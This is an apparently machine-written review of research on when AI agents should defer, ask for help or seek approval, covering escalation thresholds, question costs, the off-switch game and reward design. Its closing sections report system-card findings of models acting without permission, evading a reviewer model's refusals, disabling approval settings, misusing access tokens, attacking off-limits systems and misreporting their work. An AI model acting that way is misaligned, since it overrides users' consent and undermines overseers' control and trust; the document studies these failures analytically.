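*Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes Bayesian self-escalation, a method that lets a junior model stop partway through an answer and hand over to a senior one. The junior model starts with an estimate of its chance of success and updates it after each token it writes. One piece of evidence is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The designer measures how often each level of spread occurs in past attempts that eventually succeeded and in those that eventually failed.

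Suppose the junior model succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If the first signal is twice as common in failures as in successes, seeing it lowers the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance of success. A second signal of the same kind lowers that chance to 27%. The junior model hands over the task when its estimate falls below a threshold.

The simple threshold given earlier compares handing over now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of writing a little more and then deciding. Working backwards from the last step, and comparing a handover with the average value of continuing at each step, gives a better schedule of thresholds. In a 40-step simulation, the simple rule's threshold started at 0.83, above the starting estimate of 0.60, so the junior handed over 62% of tasks after a single token. It handed over 68% of tasks overall, with 93.4% accuracy. Under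 the better schedule, it handed over 40%, with 96.0% accuracy and less computation.

The paper proves three results about this setting:

- If the signals are independent of one another once the eventual outcome is fixed, the best policy is always a threshold on the estimated chance of success, though the threshold may rise or fall as the work proceeds.
- When the choice is between handing over and finishing alone, using an inaccurate estimate adds at most L times its average error to the expected loss. If a wrong result loses 5 and the estimates are off by 0.04 on average, the extra loss is at most 0.2.
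- This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of past attempts, so four times as many attempts halve it.

Real tokens are not independent in this way. The theory also assumes that the senior is equally reliable on every task. Under this assumption r never varies, so by the result of Madras and colleagues, the method is closer to abstention than to full learning to defer. The assumption also explains why the simulated system could beat the senior's own 90% accuracy, a result the paper tells readers to disregard.

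The paper's one test on real models used 257 short Python tasks. The junior, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of them, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, so handing over the task would not have helped in nearly half of those cases. A model that estimated r for each task could have avoided some of those handovers.

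With a threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together, the two models generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior would have alone. Letting the junior finish before deciding took 41% more tokens than the junior alone to reach about the same accuracy. These figures weight tokens from the larger and smaller models equally, which understates the compute that handovers use. The test also used a fixed threshold instead of the better schedule, and covered only one pair of models and one run.

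The estimate improved as the answer grew. Given a random pair of attempts, one that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly 51% of the time near the beginning of the answer and 76% of the time at the end. Handing over earlier therefore saves more work but relies on a less accurate estimate.

### Changing the threshold without retraining

A model trained with a reward for asking may need retraining when users become more or less busy, unless its prompt states the penalty for asking, as it does for the assistant of Berant and colleagues. Bayesian self-escalation estimates the chance of success separately, so the designer only has to recalculate the thresholds when the penalty for a handover changes or when the senior it hands over to becomes more or less reliable. The confidence reports of Che and colleagues have the same advantage.

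Joint training gives up part of this flexibility. A low α leaves the melanoma model weak on the pigmented cases that the doctor handles well. If the doctor later becomes too busy to take them, changing the threshold will return those cases to the model but won't make the model better at them. A new doctor with different strengths would also require new expert labels.

An adjustable threshold works well only if the model estimates its own accuracy well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's escalation choices implied an average belief of 80% in its own accuracy, close to the true figure of 78%. But for particular kinds of case, the implied belief ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Moving the threshold can correct a constant bias, but here it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Mixtral 8x7B had an implied belief of 97%, although the average accuracies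 of the models tested were between 75% and 80%.

Even an estimate that is right on average may be useless. If the junior coding model reported a 62.3% chance of success on every task, its reports would match its success rate, but no threshold could separate the tasks it should keep from those it should hand over. Errors are most harmful when the model is confident. When the researcher gave 30% of the failing attempts in the simulation signals that looked like success, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though more help was needed, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

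Rewards may be able to train models to report their confidence honestly, which is necessary if they are to defer whenever confidence falls below a threshold. In *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues had copies of one model answer questions as a group. One copy received the question but could not search, so it asked two helpers, one with access to Wikipedia and the other to medical abstracts. Each helper could search or answer from memory, and could mark its answer as confident or uncertain. The group shared one reward, its accuracy minus a penalty for each search. Helpers received no direct reward for marking an answer as uncertain, but a confident mistake could lead the group to the wrong answer.

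A simplified version with two helpers shows when this works. Suppose a helper is right 30% of the time from memory, 80% after a search with the better tool and 40% after a search with the other. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, in the only stable arrangement the helper with the better tool searches and answers confidently, while the other answers from memory and says it is uncertain. If the tools are about equally good, there may be two stable arrangements, and a confident answer no longer shows which tool was better. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, training in the full game improved the model's choice of when to search and made its expressions of uncertainty more accurate, including on two question sets it had not trained on. But a label of "confident" or "uncertain" is coarser than a probability, and the search penalty still influences what the model learns.

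### When earlier actions change what can be handed over

A doctor who receives a skin image sees the same image the model saw, but a data engineer who takes over the sales report has to work with whatever the agent has left behind. Suppose the engineer has a 95% chance of producing a correct report before the agent's script runs, but only 60% after it has overwritten last year's table. With V = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.5, the agent should defer when p is below 0.85 before the script runs, and below 0.5 afterwards. An agent with p = 0.7 should therefore hand over before the script runs and continue alone after it. Continuing is correct at that point, but a rule applied only to that choice would miss the earlier mistake of running the script without asking.

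Bayesian self-escalation makes decisions in sequence, but it assumes that each step only adds evidence and uses computation, without changing the senior's chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for a short program, since the senior can discard the draft, but not for an agent that sends emails or deletes files. The Python test measured the senior's success rate by having it solve each task once from the beginning, so it did not show how well the senior would finish work that the junior had started.

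Collecting expert labels is also harder for long tasks. In image classification, the model and the expert can each label the same image, and a researcher can compare their answers. To learn whether a handover at step 12 of a long task would have helped, the researcher must copy the whole environment at that step and finish the task twice, once with the agent continuing and once with the expert taking over. Each possible handover point needs its own copy, and a human expert might spend an hour on each.

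Changing the threshold also changes which situations arise. Raising it makes the agent defer earlier, so the agent rarely reaches the half-finished states in the old data. If the designer lowers it, the agent continues into states where it used to stop, and the designer may never have checked its confidence there. The designer can still change the threshold without retraining, but may need new data for the estimates behind it. The conformal guarantee has the same weakness, since it requires new situations to resemble the practice ones.

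Guarantees for single decisions also weaken over a long task. If the actions the robot keeps include the correct one 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, they will include it at every step in only 12% of 20-step tasks. To reach 90% for the whole task, the robot would need about 99.5% at each step, which would mean many more questions. Ren and colleagues instead set the cut-off using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step of each practice task. The guarantee then covers the whole task, provided that people answer correctly when asked. But one difficult step in a practice task can lower the cut-off for every step, so the robot may also ask about easy actions.

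## What a question costs the person who answers it

In the example from Wang and colleagues, the sales-report agent and a second coding agent both have questions for the same person. The second agent is building a checkout for that person and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the person answers that question first, the sales report has to wait.

So far the cost of asking, c, has been a single number covering interruption, answering time and delay. Interruption and answering time may vary little between questions, but delay depends on when the person is next free and how many other agents are waiting. The break-even rule also leaves out the option of looking for the answer in old files or emails.

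### Searching, working or asking

Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing detail, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on searching or working. If a search then finds the answer, the agent withdraws the question. The person is free in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. Each search, notification and answer incurs a penalty, as does each period in which a task remains unfinished.

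Suppose an agent has no other work, stops searching once it has asked, and has no rivals for the person's attention. It waits 1/a periods on average, so the question costs

notification fee + answering fee + (delay charge)/a.

If all three charges are 1, the total for the same question is 3 when the person is always free, 4 when they are free half the time, and 12 when they are free a tenth of the time.

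Searching may avoid the question altogether, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let s be the chance that the records contain the answer, and f the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

sf(1 − f)^k / (1 − s + s(1 − f)^k).

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, then to 14%, 8% and 4% after each further failure, because every failure is evidence that the answer isn't there.

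In Wang and colleagues' example, the person is free half the time, a search costs 0.1, and an answer and a period of delay each cost 1. The best time to ask then depends on the notification fee:

| Notification fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

The fee for asking has to roughly double to justify each additional search before the agent asks. Once the agent has asked, the fee no longer affects what it should do, so it should keep searching while the person is busy, until five searches have failed. If the fee is low, the agent should therefore ask immediately and search while it waits.

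### Why other work can be a reason to ask early

In the model, an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a single search settles whether they do. The person is again free half the time, a search costs 0.1 and the other charges are 1. The total expected costs are as follows.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
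|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search, since it would otherwise sit idle until the person replied. If it has one unit of work left, searching would delay that work, but the person can answer while the agent works. The agent should therefore ask first, and the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

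The advantage is small here, but when agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

The advantage of asking first also depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If asking ended the search, the agent with one unit of work would do better to search first, at a total cost of 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost but uses more of the person's time, so judging the designs by the number of questions asked would make the better one look worse.

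### Several agents and one person

Answering one agent delays the others. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers them, with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is free half the time. The person should answer the agent with the higher penalty first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total penalty. If ten agents are waiting with a penalty of 1 per period each, a question from an eleventh such agent adds 20 to the total, on top of the 2 it would have added with nobody else waiting.

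Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task can always determine which question the person should answer first. In their counterexample, the person is always free but can answer only one question per period. Task A has a delay charge of 4, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B has a charge of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a charge of 0.5, and only the person can settle it.

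| Agents waiting | Total cost if A goes first | Total cost if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding C reverses the order. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still need the person. If the person answers B first while the agent on A searches, that agent will probably find the answer itself, leaving the person free for C. A and B haven't changed, so a score computed from each task alone would give the same order in both cases. Such reversals are rare. In random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two 2.0% of the time.

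The researchers' policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds these amounts to the tasks' separate costs. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, few enough to calculate the best possible policy. The total cost of the researchers' policy was on average 0.07% above the optimum. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than following a rule that finishes other work, searches once and then asks.

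Most of that saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The full policy saved only 1.1% on average compared with a policy that made this choice well for each agent but ignored the delay to others, so accounting for that delay usually mattered little in small groups. But in simulations with 48 tasks, the full policy saved an average of 12.1% compared with the same policy.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person answering. When the person was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy that ignored delays to others never searched and asked 4.0 questions per group. The full policy, which accounted for those delays, searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions, lowering total cost by 11.2% on average. The savings varied widely over the ten groups, but the average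 was close to the predicted 9.4%. When the person was always free and searches were expensive, the two policies behaved identically.

The agents in this model never guess, and any answer they get by asking or searching is correct. The model therefore covers the choice between asking and searching, but not between asking and acting on a best guess.

### Experts with a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for the risk of a wrong answer. A language model answers cases as they arrive, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the case to a queue for review by experts, who are assumed to be always right. The system incurs one penalty for accepting a wrong answer, another for each review, and a third in each round for every case in the queue.

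The best policy has the same form as the break-even rule. If E is the charge for an error, the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M/E,

where M is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue. M includes the review and the extra waiting that the case causes, so it grows with the queue.

Suppose the penalty is 2 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.1 for each round a case is held, and the experts finish a case in half of the rounds. If no more cases arrive, M is 0.35 when the queue is empty and 1.35 when five cases are waiting, so the threshold for deferring falls from 82.5% to 32.5%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should therefore go to the experts when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when five cases are waiting.

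The experts' speed matters as much. In a simulation with these charges, when the experts went from having a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round to handling every case immediately, the average threshold rose from 27% to 87.5% and the share of correct answers rose from 77% to 99%.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, and it can learn this only from cases the experts have reviewed. If a few lucky answers make the model look reliable, the system stops deferring similar cases and never gets the reviews that would correct the mistake. An agent that never asks during training has much the same problem. The researchers' algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews.

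One of their experiments isolates the effect of ignoring the queue. Two versions of the algorithm handled 50,000 medical exam questions answered by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both estimated the model's accuracy in the same way, but one calculated M from the queue and the other always set M to the review charge of 0.25. The table shows each version's extra cost compared with the best policy for a system that knows the model's accuracy from the start.

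| Chance that the experts finish a case in a round | Uses the queue | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

When experts answer immediately, 0.25 is the correct value of M and the versions are identical. When experts were slow, the fixed-charge version kept deferring cases until the queue was full. It then had to accept the model's answers, even on cases that needed an expert more than those already waiting.

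### How the value of an answer changes during a task

An answer can also be less useful if it comes late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they would have asked. They used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each model and task, they counted how many actions the model needed with full instructions. They then removed the tool for asking and inserted a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. A typical message began "By the way, I should have mentioned".

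The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A task with a missing goal is unclear about what to produce, one with a missing input omits where the data is, and one with a missing constraint omits a rule or limit.

| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
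| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, where agents combine many tools in short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task raised the success rate by 38 percentage points. The gain fell to 10 points at 30% and disappeared by 70%. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file, but the agents produced a different format by default. An early message fixed this immediately. When the message came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

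In the break-even rule, r falls as the agent commits to a guess. A question worth asking at the start may not be worth asking later, even if the person is no busier and the agent is no more certain.

The figures reported by Gulati and colleagues do not generally support their conclusion that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through the task. The clearest drop below the baseline of never receiving the information, for inputs on MCP-Atlas, amounts to about two of 28 combinations of model and task. Each row of the table is based on 18 to 31 such combinations, so small differences mean little. On the third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions that the timing of missing information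 about goals had no clear effect.

Late answers also wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of the agent's earlier actions that did not appear in runs with full instructions rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something useful.

The models did not ask especially early when they had the choice. In 300 separate sessions on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

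These results complicate the advice to keep working while a question is pending. In Wang and colleagues' model, that work never depends on the answer, so none of it is lost. An agent that doesn't know its goal may have little work it can do without the answer. It should still ask early, but waiting for the reply may be better than building on a guess.

### What a single price does in training

A reward that subtracts the same amount for every question does not reflect any of these differences. Suppose the sales-report agent trains with c = 0.5, V = 1 and L = 4, and learns to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. The table shows what happens if it keeps that threshold when the person's situation changes.

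| Person | Actual c | Should ask if p is below | Error by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.98 | Acts alone when p is between 0.90 and 0.98 |
| As in training | 0.5 | 0.90 | None |
| Busy | 2 | 0.60 | Asks when p is between 0.60 and 0.90 |

The same agent asks busy people for help too often and idle people too rarely. When the person is busy and the agent is 80% sure, it asks and earns −1 on average, although acting alone would have earned 0. When the person is idle and the agent is 95% sure, it acts alone and earns 0.75 on average, although asking would have earned 0.9.

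This is an inference from the break-even rule. None of these researchers trained a language-model agent with one fixed penalty for asking and then varied how busy the person was. The experiment with a fixed penalty for review comes closest, and it supports the prediction about busy people, though the penalty was part of a deferral rule rather than a training reward. The prediction about idle people has less support. In the simulation with experts of different speeds, a fixed threshold of 27%, suited to the slowest experts, would stop many poor answers from reaching experts who had nothing else to do, but nobody tested this.

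A trained agent might also adjust how often it asks, without further training. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions when its prompt described a busy executive instead of a waiting supervisor. An agent whose prompt includes a figure for how much each question burdens the person answering, like the assistant of Berant and colleagues, could adjust more precisely, but someone has to supply the right figure. A single agent cannot calculate it without knowing what the other agents are waiting for, so the calculation would have to be done by a program that sees every pending question.

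That program would need to estimate the probability that the person is free. In Wang and colleagues' tests on four-task cases, underestimating this probability by 0.2 raised their policy's average excess cost from 0.10% to 0.74%, and to 10.3% in the worst case. The program would also need to estimate how much the interruption itself burdens the person. Wang and colleagues chose their notification and answering costs, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes its review and holding costs, and the messages that Gulati and colleagues inserted took nobody's time, so none of the three measured how much a question burdens a real person.

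## Asking for approval rather than information

If the sales-report agent finds the right time zone in old files, it no longer needs to ask, and the report will be just as good. The agent might then prepare a script that would overwrite last year's sales table. The same files might show that the user approved three similar scripts in the spring and so would probably approve this one, but the agent still needs to ask because permission, unlike information, has to come from someone entitled to give it.

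A person can give permission in advance. If the user's first message told the agent to recalculate last year's table and overwrite it, asking again would only interrupt them. An agent can check the record for permission the user has already given, but it can't treat its own prediction that the user would say yes as permission.

### Why a confident agent does not ask

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the user would want the script to run, with V = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.5 as before. If the user refuses, the agent can save the recalculated days in a new table, so asking always leads to a good report. Running the script without asking is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90 on average, and asking is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. By the break-even rule, the agent should run the script without asking, because it is already almost sure what the user would say.

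For asking to score higher, the reward must subtract something whenever the agent acts without permission, even if the user likes the result. If this penalty is F, acting earns 0.90 − F, so an agent that maximises its reward asks only when F is above 0.40. In general, the condition is

F > c − (1 − p)(V + L).

The right side is never larger than c, so a penalty slightly above c is enough no matter how confident the agent is. A reward based only on the result has no such penalty, so a correct table gets the same score whether or not the agent had permission to overwrite the old one.

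A designer might instead penalize the agent only when the user dislikes what it did. This amounts to raising L, and the increase has to be much larger for a confident agent.

| Agent's confidence, p | Penalty if it applies to every unapproved action | Extra penalty if it applies only to unwelcome actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 0.95 | above 0.25 | above 5 |
| 0.98 | above 0.40 | above 20 |
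| 0.99 | above 0.45 | above 45 |
| 0.999 | above 0.495 | above 495 |

Penalising only unwelcome actions also rewards the agent for predicting the user's wishes more accurately, which gives it even less reason to ask. Penalising every unapproved action avoids this, but the training environment then has to record what the user approved. If the environment detects only one unapproved action in ten, the penalty F must be above 4 to have the same effect at p = 0.98.

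Over 50 scripts like this one, an agent that always acts earns 45 on average and runs one script the user didn't want, while an agent that always asks earns 25. Using such a penalty to make the agent always ask therefore means giving up 20 units on average. That makes sense if L understates the harm or if the agent's confidence is unreliable. It can also make sense if people have a right to decide about their own records and money, even when someone else could predict their decision.

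### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known AI safety model intended to give a machine a reason to defer without penalizing disobedience. The game has two players, a person and a robot that is unsure what the person wants. The robot moves first. In the sales-table example, it can run the script immediately, which leaves the person no chance to intervene; it can turn itself off; or it can announce the script and wait while the person decides whether to let it continue.

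Suppose the robot aims to serve the person, who wants the script with probability p. Running a wanted script is worth 1, running an unwanted one is worth −4, and turning off is worth 0. Waiting for the person's decision carries no penalty, and a refusal ends the task. If the person always decides correctly, only wanted scripts run, so waiting has an expected value of p. Running the script without waiting has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p). The last column of the table shows how often the person could err, by approving an unwanted script or refusing a wanted one, before waiting stopped being the robot's best choice.

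| Robot's confidence, p | Running the script | Waiting | Gain over the next best choice | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Waiting helps most at p = 0.8, where running the script and turning off are equally good. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and disappears when it is certain. Human error also matters more when the robot is confident. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, a robot that is 90% sure should still wait, but one that is 98% sure does better by going ahead.

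*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics. The original paper assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people's mistakes follow a standard formula called soft-max, in which people are more likely to choose better options. The later paper describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic.

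In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person sends a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person can make mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty is not always enough, as the robot at 98% shows. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore their own uncertainty.

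### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The robot in this game waits only because it can learn something from the person's decision. It treats permission as information, so it has no reason to wait if it can get the same information another way. An assistant that has worked for someone for years may predict their decisions very well and, by the logic of the game, should consult them less and less. The signalling paper leaves open whether a designer could give the robot starting beliefs that favour deferring.

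Mistaken confidence is more dangerous. If a robot is certain that the user wants the script but the true probability is 0.5, it runs the script and earns −1.5 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 0.5. The game therefore protects people least when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when a veto would be most useful. This is a practical concern because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models often overestimated their accuracy on particular kinds of cases.

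The game also has no penalty for waiting. If it had one, the robot would be in the same position as Horvitz's LookOut and should wait only when its confidence is in a middle range. A robot that is 98% sure gains 0.08 from waiting, so a penalty of 0.1 would make it act alone.

The most important objection for trained agents is that the robot in the game already aims at what the person wants. Training on an outcome reward favours whatever scores well, and the score may not depend on the person's wishes at all. A coding agent could be very unsure whether the user wants a file deleted but quite sure that the tests will pass afterwards, and the game gives it no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to argue for designing agents that are uncertain about their own goals. They do not predict that ordinary training will produce such agents.

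### When users ask to review the work first

In the action tasks of Li and colleagues' browser tests, some simulated users wanted to review the work before the agent submitted anything, and others told it to act. The nine models asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted a review, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of those where the user told them to act. So agents that rarely asked about missing details in the information tasks were fairly responsive when a user said they wanted to be consulted.

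These percentages are not error rates. In the other 22% of the review runs, an agent could have respected the user's wish by preparing a draft and stopping. Some of the questions in the 16% may have been about missing details, which a user does not provide just by giving permission to act. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in about half of all the action runs with rewritten requests, and in 25% and 28%, respectively, of the action runs with the original instructions.

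The way these tasks are scored shows how a reward could discourage agents from asking for approval. A program checks the final state of the website. If the user asks for a draft and the agent leaves it unsent, nothing on the site changes, so the agent fails. Li and colleagues examined 343 action runs that scored lower than the same model had scored with the original instructions. In 138 of them (40%), the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft, a review or the chance to finish the task themselves. About 119 others also ended before the final step, though the user had not asked for any of these.

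If a developer used this checker as a training reward, an agent that ignored the request for a review and submitted the right form would score 1, while an agent that respected the request would score 0. F, as defined above, would be negative, so training would encourage the agent to act without permission. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not train any models, but it applies to any training environment that checks only whether the final step happened.

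Replacing the checker with the user's own rating would not fully solve the problem. In the 138 runs where the agent stopped correctly, the simulated users judged the task done 62% of the time when they saw the agent's reply. After learning that the website had not changed, they judged it done only 7% of the time, because they still had the original instruction, which told the agent to submit. In one task, a retired user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both stopped before sending it, but the simulated user gave the first 5 out of 5 and the second 2 out of 5. The checker failed both.

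GPT-5.6 Terra played the users and also judged which of them had asked for a review. Two human annotators checked several of its other judgements, but not these.

### A written rule for when to pause

Developers publish safety test results for new models in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without a confirmation policy, which contains instructions on when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI trains Astra to follow this policy and gives it to deployed agents by default.

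The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
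| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The written policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths without retraining. Sol could evidently recognise a purchase and stop before making it, but often did not unless its instructions required approval. The policy is based on the type of action, so it can require approval even at p = 0.98, where the agent would act under the break-even rule.

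OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not show how often the models make them in ordinary use. The table also counts only bad outcomes, so an agent that requested approval before every click would do well in it. The figures are from Astra's launch, and OpenAI added results from revised versions of some of its alignment tests later in September.

Other tests began just after something had blocked the agent. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews some risky commands and can refuse them. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around these refusals in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never tried. Some obstacles were instead software warnings, such as access-denied errors, from which the agent had to infer a refusal. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of these runs and Astra in 19%.

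The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which cannot give a person's consent even if the information in them is correct. In some of these cases, Astra had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

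Clearer instructions also reduced attacks here. Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

Anthropic reports a similar tendency, though not in terms of permission. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

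### Whether training rewards are responsible

According to OpenAI, models show misaligned behaviour in coding mainly because they are too eager to finish the task and because they read instructions too permissively, assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. That assumption amounts to treating expected permission as if it had been given.

OpenAI found examples by rerunning the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation. In one, the user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. Problems this serious were rare, with OpenAI's monitor flagging 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

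This explanation rests on the models' written reasoning and does not trace the behaviour to a reward. OpenAI does disclose that Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they occur, which is the kind of penalty that F represents. To see whether the lesson carried over to a new situation, it gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed a second copy of the answer in a system they had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.)

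The result is consistent with the penalty having taught Astra a general respect for limits. But OpenAI also changed Astra's early training data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and it reported no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it knew it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

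*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of an Anthropic system card, similarly argues that the card lists risky actions taken without permission, such as sending emails, but does not investigate what in training produces them. The critique adds that Anthropic's remedy, a change to the prompts in Claude Code, does not work for agents that operate graphical software.

The cause of the most prominent recent case also has not been established. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story that CNA carried on 28 September 2026. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to report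 accurately what it had or hadn't done.

The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at finishing difficult work without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, where a model gives up before completing a task. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness".

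A single training reward could produce both changes. Stopping because a task is difficult and stopping for approval both leave the work unfinished, at least temporarily, so a reward that penalises unfinished work could discourage both. Che and colleagues found a similar spillover with abstention, where penalties on hard questions also made a model decline easy ones. Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause of the regression.
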